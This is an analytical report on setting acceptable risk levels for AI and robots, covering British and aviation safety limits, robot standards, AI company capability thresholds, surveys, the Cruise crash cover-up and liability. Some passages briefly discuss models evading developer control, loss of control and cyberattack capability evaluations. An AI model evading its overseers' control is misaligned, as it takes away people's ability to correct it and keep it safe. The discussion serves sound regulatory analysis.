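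With a slope of −2, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. If the steeper line also passes through HSE's point for 50 deaths, the limit becomes 0.5/N² a year. The steady machine then exceeds its limit twofold, and the disaster machine exceeds its limit 2,000-fold. A regulator who chooses the steeper line is therefore judging that 1,000 deaths at once are much worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and needs a reason for that judgement, such as the disruption a disaster causes. If the assessor has already added the disruption to the expected harm, using the steeper line counts it twice.

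The answer also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE assesses everything one company controls on a site as a whole. Engineers who study a single type of accident commonly make its limit ten times stricter, to leave room for the other types. Nobody has settled what should count as one activity for AI. If ten companies each ran a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of a separate disaster, each would meet the limit, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 500.

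### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation sets a limit for each possible failure rather than one for the whole aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration revised its rule in August 2024 (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). The rule's text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that a single fault could cause. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), the phrase means in Europe that nobody expects the failure to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. The numerical limit is one in a billion per flight-hour.

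European guidance explains where the number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That made one per ten million hours a reasonable ceiling for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight-hours.

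Aviation's hourly limit suits the number of hours that aircraft fly. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours, so at that limit each type of catastrophic failure would have about a 9% chance of happening in the fleet during that time. A fleet of 100,000 warehouse robots working 500 million hours a year could meet the same limit and still have each type of failure about once every two years. A regulator who applies aviation's limit to robots therefore has to adjust it for the size of the fleet.

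No test flight programme could demonstrate a rate this low, so manufacturers support the claim with an analysis of the design. They list the possible failures, trace the causes of each with a fault tree, and combine the measured failure rates of the parts. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on calculating the average probability per flight-hour and on justifying the assumptions and data.

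Shared causes of failure matter in aviation too. If a flight computer and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of those failures comes from a cause that disables both, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), warned that one protective principle, such as having a backup, is seldom enough. The ban on catastrophes caused by a single fault adds protection because it applies even if the calculated probability is wrong.

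For software, aircraft manufacturers rely on a controlled development process set out in a standard called DO-178, which requires them to trace every requirement through to the code and its tests. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft crash has come from a failure of software certified this way. That record doesn't count crashes in which the software did what its designers specified but the specification was unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software worked as specified, but the specification let it push the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

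### Robots: a limit for the stop circuit

Robot makers have numerical limits too, but only for safety functions, the parts of the control system that protect people. An example is the circuit that stops an arm when somebody opens a gate. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions into five performance levels, from *a* to *e*, by how often they fail dangerously. Level *d*, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. Level *e* allows one every 10 million to 100 million hours.

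At level *d*, 10,000 robots each working 5,000 hours a year would have 5 to 50 dangerous failures of the stop function a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failed stop function can cause injury only if the robot needs to be stopped before someone finds the fault.

The performance level does not count bad decisions by the robot's controller. Suppose a kitchen robot's learned controller swings an arm towards a person once in 10,000 hours, and a separate sensor detects this in time and triggers the stop in 99 cases out of 100. That leaves one unstopped dangerous movement per million hours, even if the stop circuit never fails. Raising the circuit from level *d* to level *e* would not prevent it. The maker would have to improve the controller or the sensor, or make the arm too weak to injure anyone.

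Robots that balance are also harder to stop safely. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe without power, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. A standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and not to robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. It would therefore not cover the public shows in China where humanoids have grabbed or kicked people.

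ISO 13482, the standard for robots that work among the public, dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the revision, which covers personal and commercial robots and takes account of physical contact between robots and people. In June 2026, the revision was a final draft awaiting formal approval.

The EU's Machinery Regulation deals more directly with learned controllers. It was adopted in 2023 and, as later corrected, applies from January 20, 2027. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within the task and space its maker defined, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. A controller that only controls how the robot walks or reaches would not need this assessment. The regulation sets no limit on how often a learned controller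 may make mistakes.

### AI companies: thresholds of ability

Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of stating probabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without such safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR in which nine of twelve company policies had capability thresholds.

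OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking is an example of a capability threshold. One way a model can reach it is by carrying out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI can test this before release by giving the model a practice network to attack. To state a probability of disaster instead, the company would have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. It would also have no past cases to use in estimating the probability of losing control of a model.

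Ziosi and colleagues argue that this approach is weak because ability is only a stand-in for risk. A model that can break into company networks is much less dangerous if only fifty vetted security researchers can use it than if a hundred million strangers can, but its test score is the same either way. Companies therefore can't tell how strong their safeguards need to be from a threshold that doesn't account for who has access. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that companies often leave no safety margin for tests that underestimate a model, and rarely say how to judge several risks together.

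Companies' thresholds also differ. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's published policy had no threshold for hacking. The policy therefore required no precautions for this ability, though Anthropic may still have taken some.

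Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding this one may protect nobody. This argument is sound for a single release, and it matches the rule that an assessor should compare a technology with the realistic alternative.

A model's marginal risk is measured against a baseline that can rise with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1 in 1,000, and each new model raises it by 10%. Every company can truthfully say that its model adds little risk to what is already available, yet after 24 releases the chance is about 1 in 100. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, and warn that the total risk could grow without anyone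 noticing. Marginal risk is useful for comparing two choices, but only a limit on total risk can prevent this gradual increase.

### What American law calls a catastrophe

Two state laws define the outcome that AI companies have to guard against. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. New York's legislature first passed a version of the bill in June 2025 that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

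California's figure of 50 happens to match HSE's, but only HSE limits how often such an accident may happen. Under California's law, one company could decide that a 1 in 100 chance of 50 deaths is not "material", while another could decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance is. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a shared standard.

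### Two proposals for numbers

Levy and Perl want governments to fill this gap in two stages. First, a regulator publicly fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. Then a statistical test checks whether the system stays within that limit. The test needs no access to the system's internal workings, and the developer repeats it after every significant update.

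Levy and Perl's example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. The regulator sets the limit at one failure in a billion hours and divides it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The test takes images that the system classifies correctly, alters each one slightly many times, and records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would score higher than the right one. Levy and Perl describe the procedure but have not carried it out on a real braking system.

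The method's error can be far larger than the limit of one in a billion. In one check against exact results, it estimated a success rate of 94.44% when the true rate was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times the limit. A bell curve that fits ordinary scores well can still be badly wrong about extremely rare ones.

The number of images needed is another obstacle. Levy and Perl allow for sampling error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Measuring a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence then requires about 2 × 10^18 samples, which would take over 70,000 years at a million a second. They acknowledge that the formula is very cautious. About 4.6 billion images without a failure would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion. But a camera takes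 many images an hour, so a limit on failures per hour would require more images. The altered images would also still have to resemble what the car meets on the road.

The cautious formula needs about 2.3 million samples for a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the test could be practical for less strict limits. The first stage is useful even where the test is impractical, because a public body has to decide how much failure is acceptable before a company has a product to defend.

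Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would happen without AI. They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To reduce that added cost to $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level.

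The calculation shows why access matters as much as ability, but its numbers are weak. They rest on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and on the researchers' guesses about how much AI adds. The calculation also leaves out attacks that the same AI would help defenders prevent. A model that added $68 billion of damage and prevented $80 billion would leave society better off. The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total from many small crimes.

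Their proposed minimum standard for hacking is simpler. A model would trigger extra safeguards if it completed the 32-step attack even once with a fixed amount of computing. To avoid acting on a fluke, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

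For AI that speeds up AI research, the AI companies set no probability or expected harm. Extra safeguards would apply if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's composite of benchmark scores, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, so the model did not reach that threshold. The measure gives a late warning because it can trigger only after progress has accelerated.

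They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. Anthropic has run trials that cover nearly every step of an attack, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and the better-validated tests cover only some of the steps. There have also been almost no sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate a success rate.

### Do fixed limits help?

The best argument for a fixed limit is that it does not change when someone exaggerates the benefits. If each household robot is worth $1,000 a year, the fleet's break-even probability of disaster is about 11% a year. If the company persuades a regulator that each robot is worth $3,000, the break-even probability rises to about 32%, but HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 people stays the same. Limits also protect people who would bear most of the danger and get little of the benefit, and who can be overlooked when benefits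 and harms are added up across society.

But a limit can also forbid something that saves lives. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 400 road deaths a year but have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a shared fault that kills 500 people. HSE's limit would allow such an accident only once in 50,000 years. Enforcing it would mean 400 more road deaths a year to avoid an expected loss of half a life a year. The British scheme can avoid this because HSE allows exceptions and calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. A regulator who adopts the numbers for AI should also adopt the exceptions, and require whoever asks for one to prove the benefits.

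The other objection is that a precise limit encourages false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide how uncertain an estimate is. If we allow for mistakes in the analysis, the household fleet's yearly chance of an accident is between 2 and 12 in 1,000. About 2% of those accidents would kill 300 people, so the yearly chance of at least 50 deaths is between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 4,000. Only the first figure meets HSE's criterion, so a company that may choose its own estimate will choose that one.

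A regulator can remove that temptation by comparing the top of the range with the limit. The company then has to narrow the range with better evidence or make the robots safer. This works for the household fleet, whose range spans a factor of six, but poorly for loss of control, where informed estimates differ more than a hundredfold. In that case the top of the range would exceed almost any limit, even though the bottom might meet it.

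Where the range is that wide, requirements that don't depend on a probability estimate are more useful, such as aviation's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. A similar rule for AI could forbid any system whose only safeguard against a catastrophe is the model's own judgement. Inspectors could check compliance by examining the design and trying to defeat the other safeguards.

It also matters who sets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the FAA decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, and manufacturers have to show that they comply. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results, so a company under pressure from competitors can loosen a threshold just when a new model is about to cross it.

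## What the public accepts and who bears the risk

A regulator who sets a limit for everyone should know how much danger people are willing to accept. Surveys can help, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

### What people tell pollsters

The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a poll by the Australian think tank. The poll asked people to weigh AI's potential benefits and risks to society "on balance", and offered only two answers. Of those polled, 64% said the risks outweighed the benefits, and 34% said the benefits outweighed the risks. In 2024, 52% said the risks were greater and 45% said the benefits were.

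The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that only 46% think the risks are greater than the benefits. The survey ran from January 20 to 28, according to Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (2026). The difference from the Lowy result may come from the answer choices, since the Lowy question has no good option for someone who thinks the risks and benefits are about equal.

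Neither figure shows how large a risk people would accept. A text-message survey of 1,413 Australians by Roy Morgan in October 2025 doesn't show this either. When asked whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 25% said yes, but someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably answer either way.

Whether younger or older Americans appear more worried about AI can depend on the question. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. The youngest were the most worried, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 choosing one of the top two of five risk levels, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether they were more excited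 or more concerned about AI. The oldest were the most worried, with 73% of those aged 65 and over more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. The results may conflict because young people find AI both risky and exciting, though the two samples also differ.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Large majorities in both parties agreed with each statement, but neither statement included any downside.

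Survey questions that include a trade-off are more useful. In a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

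For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an average loss of 0.4 years, against a gain of 20 years. People who refuse that trade must have some reason other than their own life expectancy, but the result doesn't show what it is. They may care about their grandchildren, doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or pay little attention to the difference between 1% and 10%.

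### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the survey's best-known finding, 94% of respondents expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel's article does not include the question's wording, so readers can't tell whether respondents were thinking of a chatbot's bad advice, a self-driving car or human extinction.

Noetel then compares this expectation with expert forecasts. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, or one passenger per 30 million flights taken. Noetel says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts, but doesn't show the calculation.

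*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, which also produced forecasts for 2100 close to both numbers. The calculation below counts 800 million deaths (a tenth of humanity) for a catastrophe short of extinction and eight billion for extinction, and spreads the total over 75 years.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
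| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction from AI, included above | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 air deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

Noetel probably did something similar. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is between a count of 150 deaths and a figure of 590,000 that summarizes opinions about an event that has never happened. The count also leaves out aviation's unlikely catastrophes, such as airliners spreading a deadly new disease around the world.

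The result also depends on the period and on how often a person flies. The superforecasters' 0.01% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths over eight years, or 10,000 a year, about 67 times the number of air deaths. Someone who takes ten flights a year has about a 1 in 3 million chance of dying on one of them. By the superforecasters' figures, the same person has a 1 in 13,500 chance of dying from AI in an average year, which is about 220 times the risk from flying.

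Noetel compares the danger from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which presents a rare catastrophe as a steady daily loss. The superforecasters gave a 98% chance of no such catastrophe this century and a small chance of one far worse than any plane crash. If their forecasts are even roughly right, AI is much less safe than aviation, but nobody has measured it to be 4,000 times less safe.

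### Why some dangers frighten people more

People judge danger by more than expected deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year.

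Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how the public views risks. Dread is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and fall on people who did not choose them. Dangers are most unfamiliar when they are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Advanced AI has most of these features. A kitchen robot has fewer, since people can see its arms and know what it feels like to be hit.

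Strong feelings can also make people ignore how likely a harm is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. Sunstein draws on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. These were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
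| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rose, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss grew 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock grew by less than half. People who picture a robot attacking a child may react in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. This is consistent with Sunstein's worry that governments neglect unlikely disasters, because people may ignore a danger they can't easily picture.

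People also expect more safety from machines than from human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China and estimated that people would find self-driving cars as tolerable as human-driven ones only if the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard. Three studies of 4,566 people by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) provide part of the explanation. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly better than the average driver seems worse to them than their own driving.

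Some drivers who think they are safer than average are right. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all road deaths. The other nine-tenths then cause deaths at 56% of the average rate, so a self-driving car that is only 20% safer than the average driver would be more dangerous than they are. This justifies asking for a car nearly twice as safe as the average driver, but not one five times as safe.

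### Cruise: the crash and what the company left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

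Cruise's safety record was short, though people often describe this as a single event that outweighed a good record. Cruise called it the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released. One injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million.

The crash was also evidence about Cruise's other cars, because they shared the same software. The company recalled 950 cars because any of them might also have dragged a pedestrian. When a human driver does this, we learn little about how other drivers would behave. Slovic argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can matter more than its death toll suggests when people take it as a sign of worse to come, and the shared software gave people good reason to see this crash that way.

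Cruise then made things worse by not telling regulators about the dragging. The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and ignored the other driver, and Cruise's leaders focused on correcting them. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, and they asked about the dragging.

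The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, disputes part of this account. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw.

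The firm also found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal regulators a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence their investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company's written crash report left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it, even though it gave the regulators the video the same day. The admission is stronger evidence than the firm's finding, because Cruise was paying the firm.

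The official responses make it possible to separate the two reactions:

| Who responded | To the crash | To the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits because the cars were unsafe | Suspended them because Cruise misrepresented safety information |
| NHTSA | Opened an investigation, after which Cruise recalled 950 cars | $1.5 million penalty |
| Federal prosecutors | None | $500,000 fine |

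Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024).

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both safety and Cruise's lack of openness as grounds for the suspension on October 24. The safety ground alone could have justified it, because the state's rules require an immediate suspension when one is needed to protect the public. Nobody knows whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been open. After an earlier collision with a fire truck, the DMV had asked Cruise only to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

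GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, more than a year after the crash. GM (2024) cited the cost, the time needed to expand and growing competition, and did not mention the crash. Losing its permits while Waymo kept growing probably hurt Cruise, but the crash was not the only cause of Cruise's end.

The reaction to the concealment was reasonable even for someone who cares only about expected harm. Outsiders rely on a company's own reports to estimate how often its machines fail. If a company leaves out the worst fact about its worst crash, its other reports deserve less trust.

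### Mistakes to correct or values to count?

Slovic and Sunstein disagree about how governments should respond to public attitudes like these. Slovic thinks ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that their concerns about control, fairness and catastrophe are legitimate. Sunstein thinks many public demands come from mistakes about facts or from neglect of probability, and that governments should not write those mistakes into law. But he accepts that fear is itself a harm, and that a government may have to reduce it by other means when information does not.

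An assessor can separate some of the mistakes from the values by asking whether people would keep an attitude if they were better informed. Someone who avoids planes because they believe planes kill more people than cars is mistaken, but someone who knows the figures and still thinks it worse to endanger bystanders than willing passengers is expressing a value. Attitudes that change when only the wording of a question changes are unlikely to reflect values. But people can consistently give different answers when the options themselves change, as in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to regulated ones.

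Once an assessor decides that a public attitude is a value, the calculation can include it, along with the number of deaths that would result from acting on it. Suppose human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year on certain roads, and self-driving cars would cause 2,000. If people think a death caused by a machine is four times as bad as one caused by a person, the 2,000 deaths count as 8,000 and the government should refuse the cars. Refusing them would mean 2,000 more deaths a year. Many people who say they want machines to be four times as safe might change their minds when they see that number, and those who keep their view have a much stronger claim to be heard.

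The Queensland respondents who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe may have been neglecting probability, or they may have been thinking of people not yet born, and a short survey is not enough to establish which. Longer discussions, in which people hear the evidence and the counterarguments before they answer, would be a better basis for policy.

### People who never chose the risk

The woman the Cruise car dragged was not a customer and got no direct benefit from the company's service. Pedestrians, neighbours and visitors bear some of the danger from robots, while owners and users get most of the gains.

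British regulators set stricter limits on risks that people have less choice about. The Health and Safety Executive's upper limit on the yearly risk of death is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who know about the danger and are paid. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers have questioned that figure, partly because chosen activities are usually more enjoyable.

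The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test when most people both drive and walk, since each endangers the others and benefits from the same freedom to drive. The test is more workable than requiring consent from every pedestrian, because nobody could ask them all, and giving each of them a veto would forbid even ordinary cars.

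Adding up harms and benefits across society can hide a failure of this test. Suppose self-driving cars change a city's yearly road deaths as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The total falls by 40%, but walking becomes a third more dangerous. The cars pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Pedestrians could fairly object that they face more danger so that other people can be safer. The assessor should therefore report the risk to each group separately and look for a change, such as lower speeds near crossings, that makes both groups safer.

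The fairness objection seems weak in Waymo's case, because injury crashes with pedestrians fell even more than injury crashes in general. Bystanders gain from the technology without using it. Fairness is a much bigger problem for advanced AI that might cause a global catastrophe. Someone in a poor country without an AI industry would bear the same risk as shareholders in AI companies, but would get a far smaller share of the profits and have no vote in the countries that regulate those companies.

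### When companies have to pay

Compensation makes those who gain from a technology actually pay those it harms, and not just in theory. The settlement moved part of the cost of the Cruise victim's injuries to the company that profited from the cars, though it did not undo those injuries or give her a choice about taking the risk.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, also gives a company a reason to prevent it. Suppose a robot maker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $3 billion of harm. A better remote stop would halve that chance and cost $1 million a year. It would prevent 0.0005 × $3 billion = $1.5 million of expected harm a year, so a company that would have to pay for all the harm should buy it.

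Now suppose the company has only $500 million. In the worst case it goes bankrupt and pays the victims at most that amount, which is a sixth of what they lost. The stop therefore saves the company only 0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

Compulsory insurance can solve this problem. If the law requires the company to insure the full $3 billion, the insurer will charge for the whole expected harm and should offer a discount of about $1.5 million a year for the better stop. An insurer can also inspect the robots and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. But a legal minimum can be too low. In 2023 California required companies testing driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, less than Cruise paid to one injured pedestrian. GM could afford the difference, but a small company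 might not.

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. If 100,000 robotaxis each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a crash that costs $1 million, and the crashes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 crashes a year, almost always between 70 and 130. It can pay for them by charging each owner a little over $1,000 a year. If the risk instead comes from one shared fault that would make every robotaxi crash in the same year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the insurer will owe $100 billion. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive the bad year, so insurers would limit their cover or refuse it.

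Governments sometimes step in when private insurance runs out. In the United States, the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, up to roughly $16 billion today, and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. This guarantees victims some money, but it also weakens operators' reason to prevent the worst accidents, because they do not pay the full cost.

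An AI disaster that killed a million people would cause about $10 trillion in harm, more than any company or insurer could pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed holding companies liable for some of this risk before a disaster happens. If an AI system caused harm small enough for the company to pay for, but in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages to account for that risk.

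The proposal is attractive because it rewards safety before a disaster, but the damages can be very large. Suppose a type of fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and causes a small accident once every ten years on average. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion a year, so each small accident would have to carry $10 billion in punitive damages. Many companies could not pay that either. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the damages would come too late if the first accident were the catastrophe.

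Liability and insurance suit harms that can be paid for, such as crushed fingers, robotaxi crashes and perhaps faults across a fleet of household robots. When the possible loss is larger than anyone can pay, a company's promise to compensate people does not justify letting it expose them to the danger. Protecting them then depends on a regulator or legislature that is accountable to them and can refuse permission beforehand.

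## A worked assessment: one million household robots

Suppose a company has put one million robots into people's homes to cook, clean and lift things. The figures for this fleet are invented, and it is separate from the 10,000-robot fleet in the earlier examples. No fleet like it exists yet, and companies were only starting to test humanoids in homes in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026).

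| Feature of the fleet | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Use | 3,000 hours a year per robot, 3 billion in all |
| People living with the robots | 2 million |
| Deaths from faults in single robots | 3 a year |
| Deaths the robots prevent | 60 a year |
| Other benefits to users | $1 billion a year |
| Deaths if a bad update reaches every robot | 10,000 at once |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million |

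The most important failure is a malfunction with a shared cause. One night the company sends every robot an update with a hidden fault. The robots begin to move violently, and about one in 100 kills somebody before anyone can switch it off.

Nobody knows how likely this is, so it helps to work out first which probabilities would change the decision.

### What expected harm allows

In a year without a bad update, the robots do $1.6 billion of good, made up of 60 lives at $10 million each and $1 billion of other benefits. They also do $30 million of harm. A bad update would do $100 billion of harm. The break-even probability is the yearly net benefit divided by the harm of the disaster:

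($1.6 billion − $0.03 billion) / $100 billion = 1.57%

On expected harm, the robots are worth having if a bad update happens less than about once in 64 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.57% |
| A life is worth $14.2 million | 1.27% |
| Cheap alarms would prevent 40 of the 60 deaths anyway | 1.17% |
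| Other benefits are worth only $500 million | 1.07% |
| Disruption costs as much as the deaths | 0.79% |
| The update kills 100,000 people | 0.16% |

The $14.2 million is the 2025 value given in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). A higher value lowers the break-even probability because each death then counts for more against convenience.

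Convenience has a large effect on the result. At a 1.57% yearly chance of a bad update, the robots would cause an average of 160 deaths a year and prevent 60, and the $1 billion of other benefits would offset the 100 extra deaths. If only lives counted, the break-even probability would be 0.57% (57/10,000).

The disputes about tiny probabilities don't affect this case, because the harm is limited to people now alive.

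### What the British limit allows

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. The break-even probability is about 79 times higher. If the probability of such an accident falls between the two figures, the robots have a positive expected value but exceed HSE's limit.

| Yearly chance of a bad update | Average deaths caused per year | Average net lives saved per year | Average net benefit per year | British limit |
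|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5 | 55 | $1.55 billion | Just met |
| 0.05% | 8 | 52 | $1.52 billion | Exceeded |
| 0.5% | 53 | 7 | $1.07 billion | Exceeded |
| 1% | 103 | −43 | $0.57 billion | Exceeded |
| 1.57% | 160 | −100 | 0 | Exceeded |

HSE wrote its limit for industrial sites, so applying it to robots is only an analogy. The analogy has some basis, because the limit also covers a cross-country pipeline and a railway line that carries dangerous goods, but a fault in a million homes is a very different hazard from an explosion at a chemical plant.

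HSE's line for larger accidents is stricter, allowing 10,000 deaths only once in a million years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, used the same line. But it also said that HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce risk reductions on societal grounds alone, so even in Britain crossing the line did not automatically lead to a ban.

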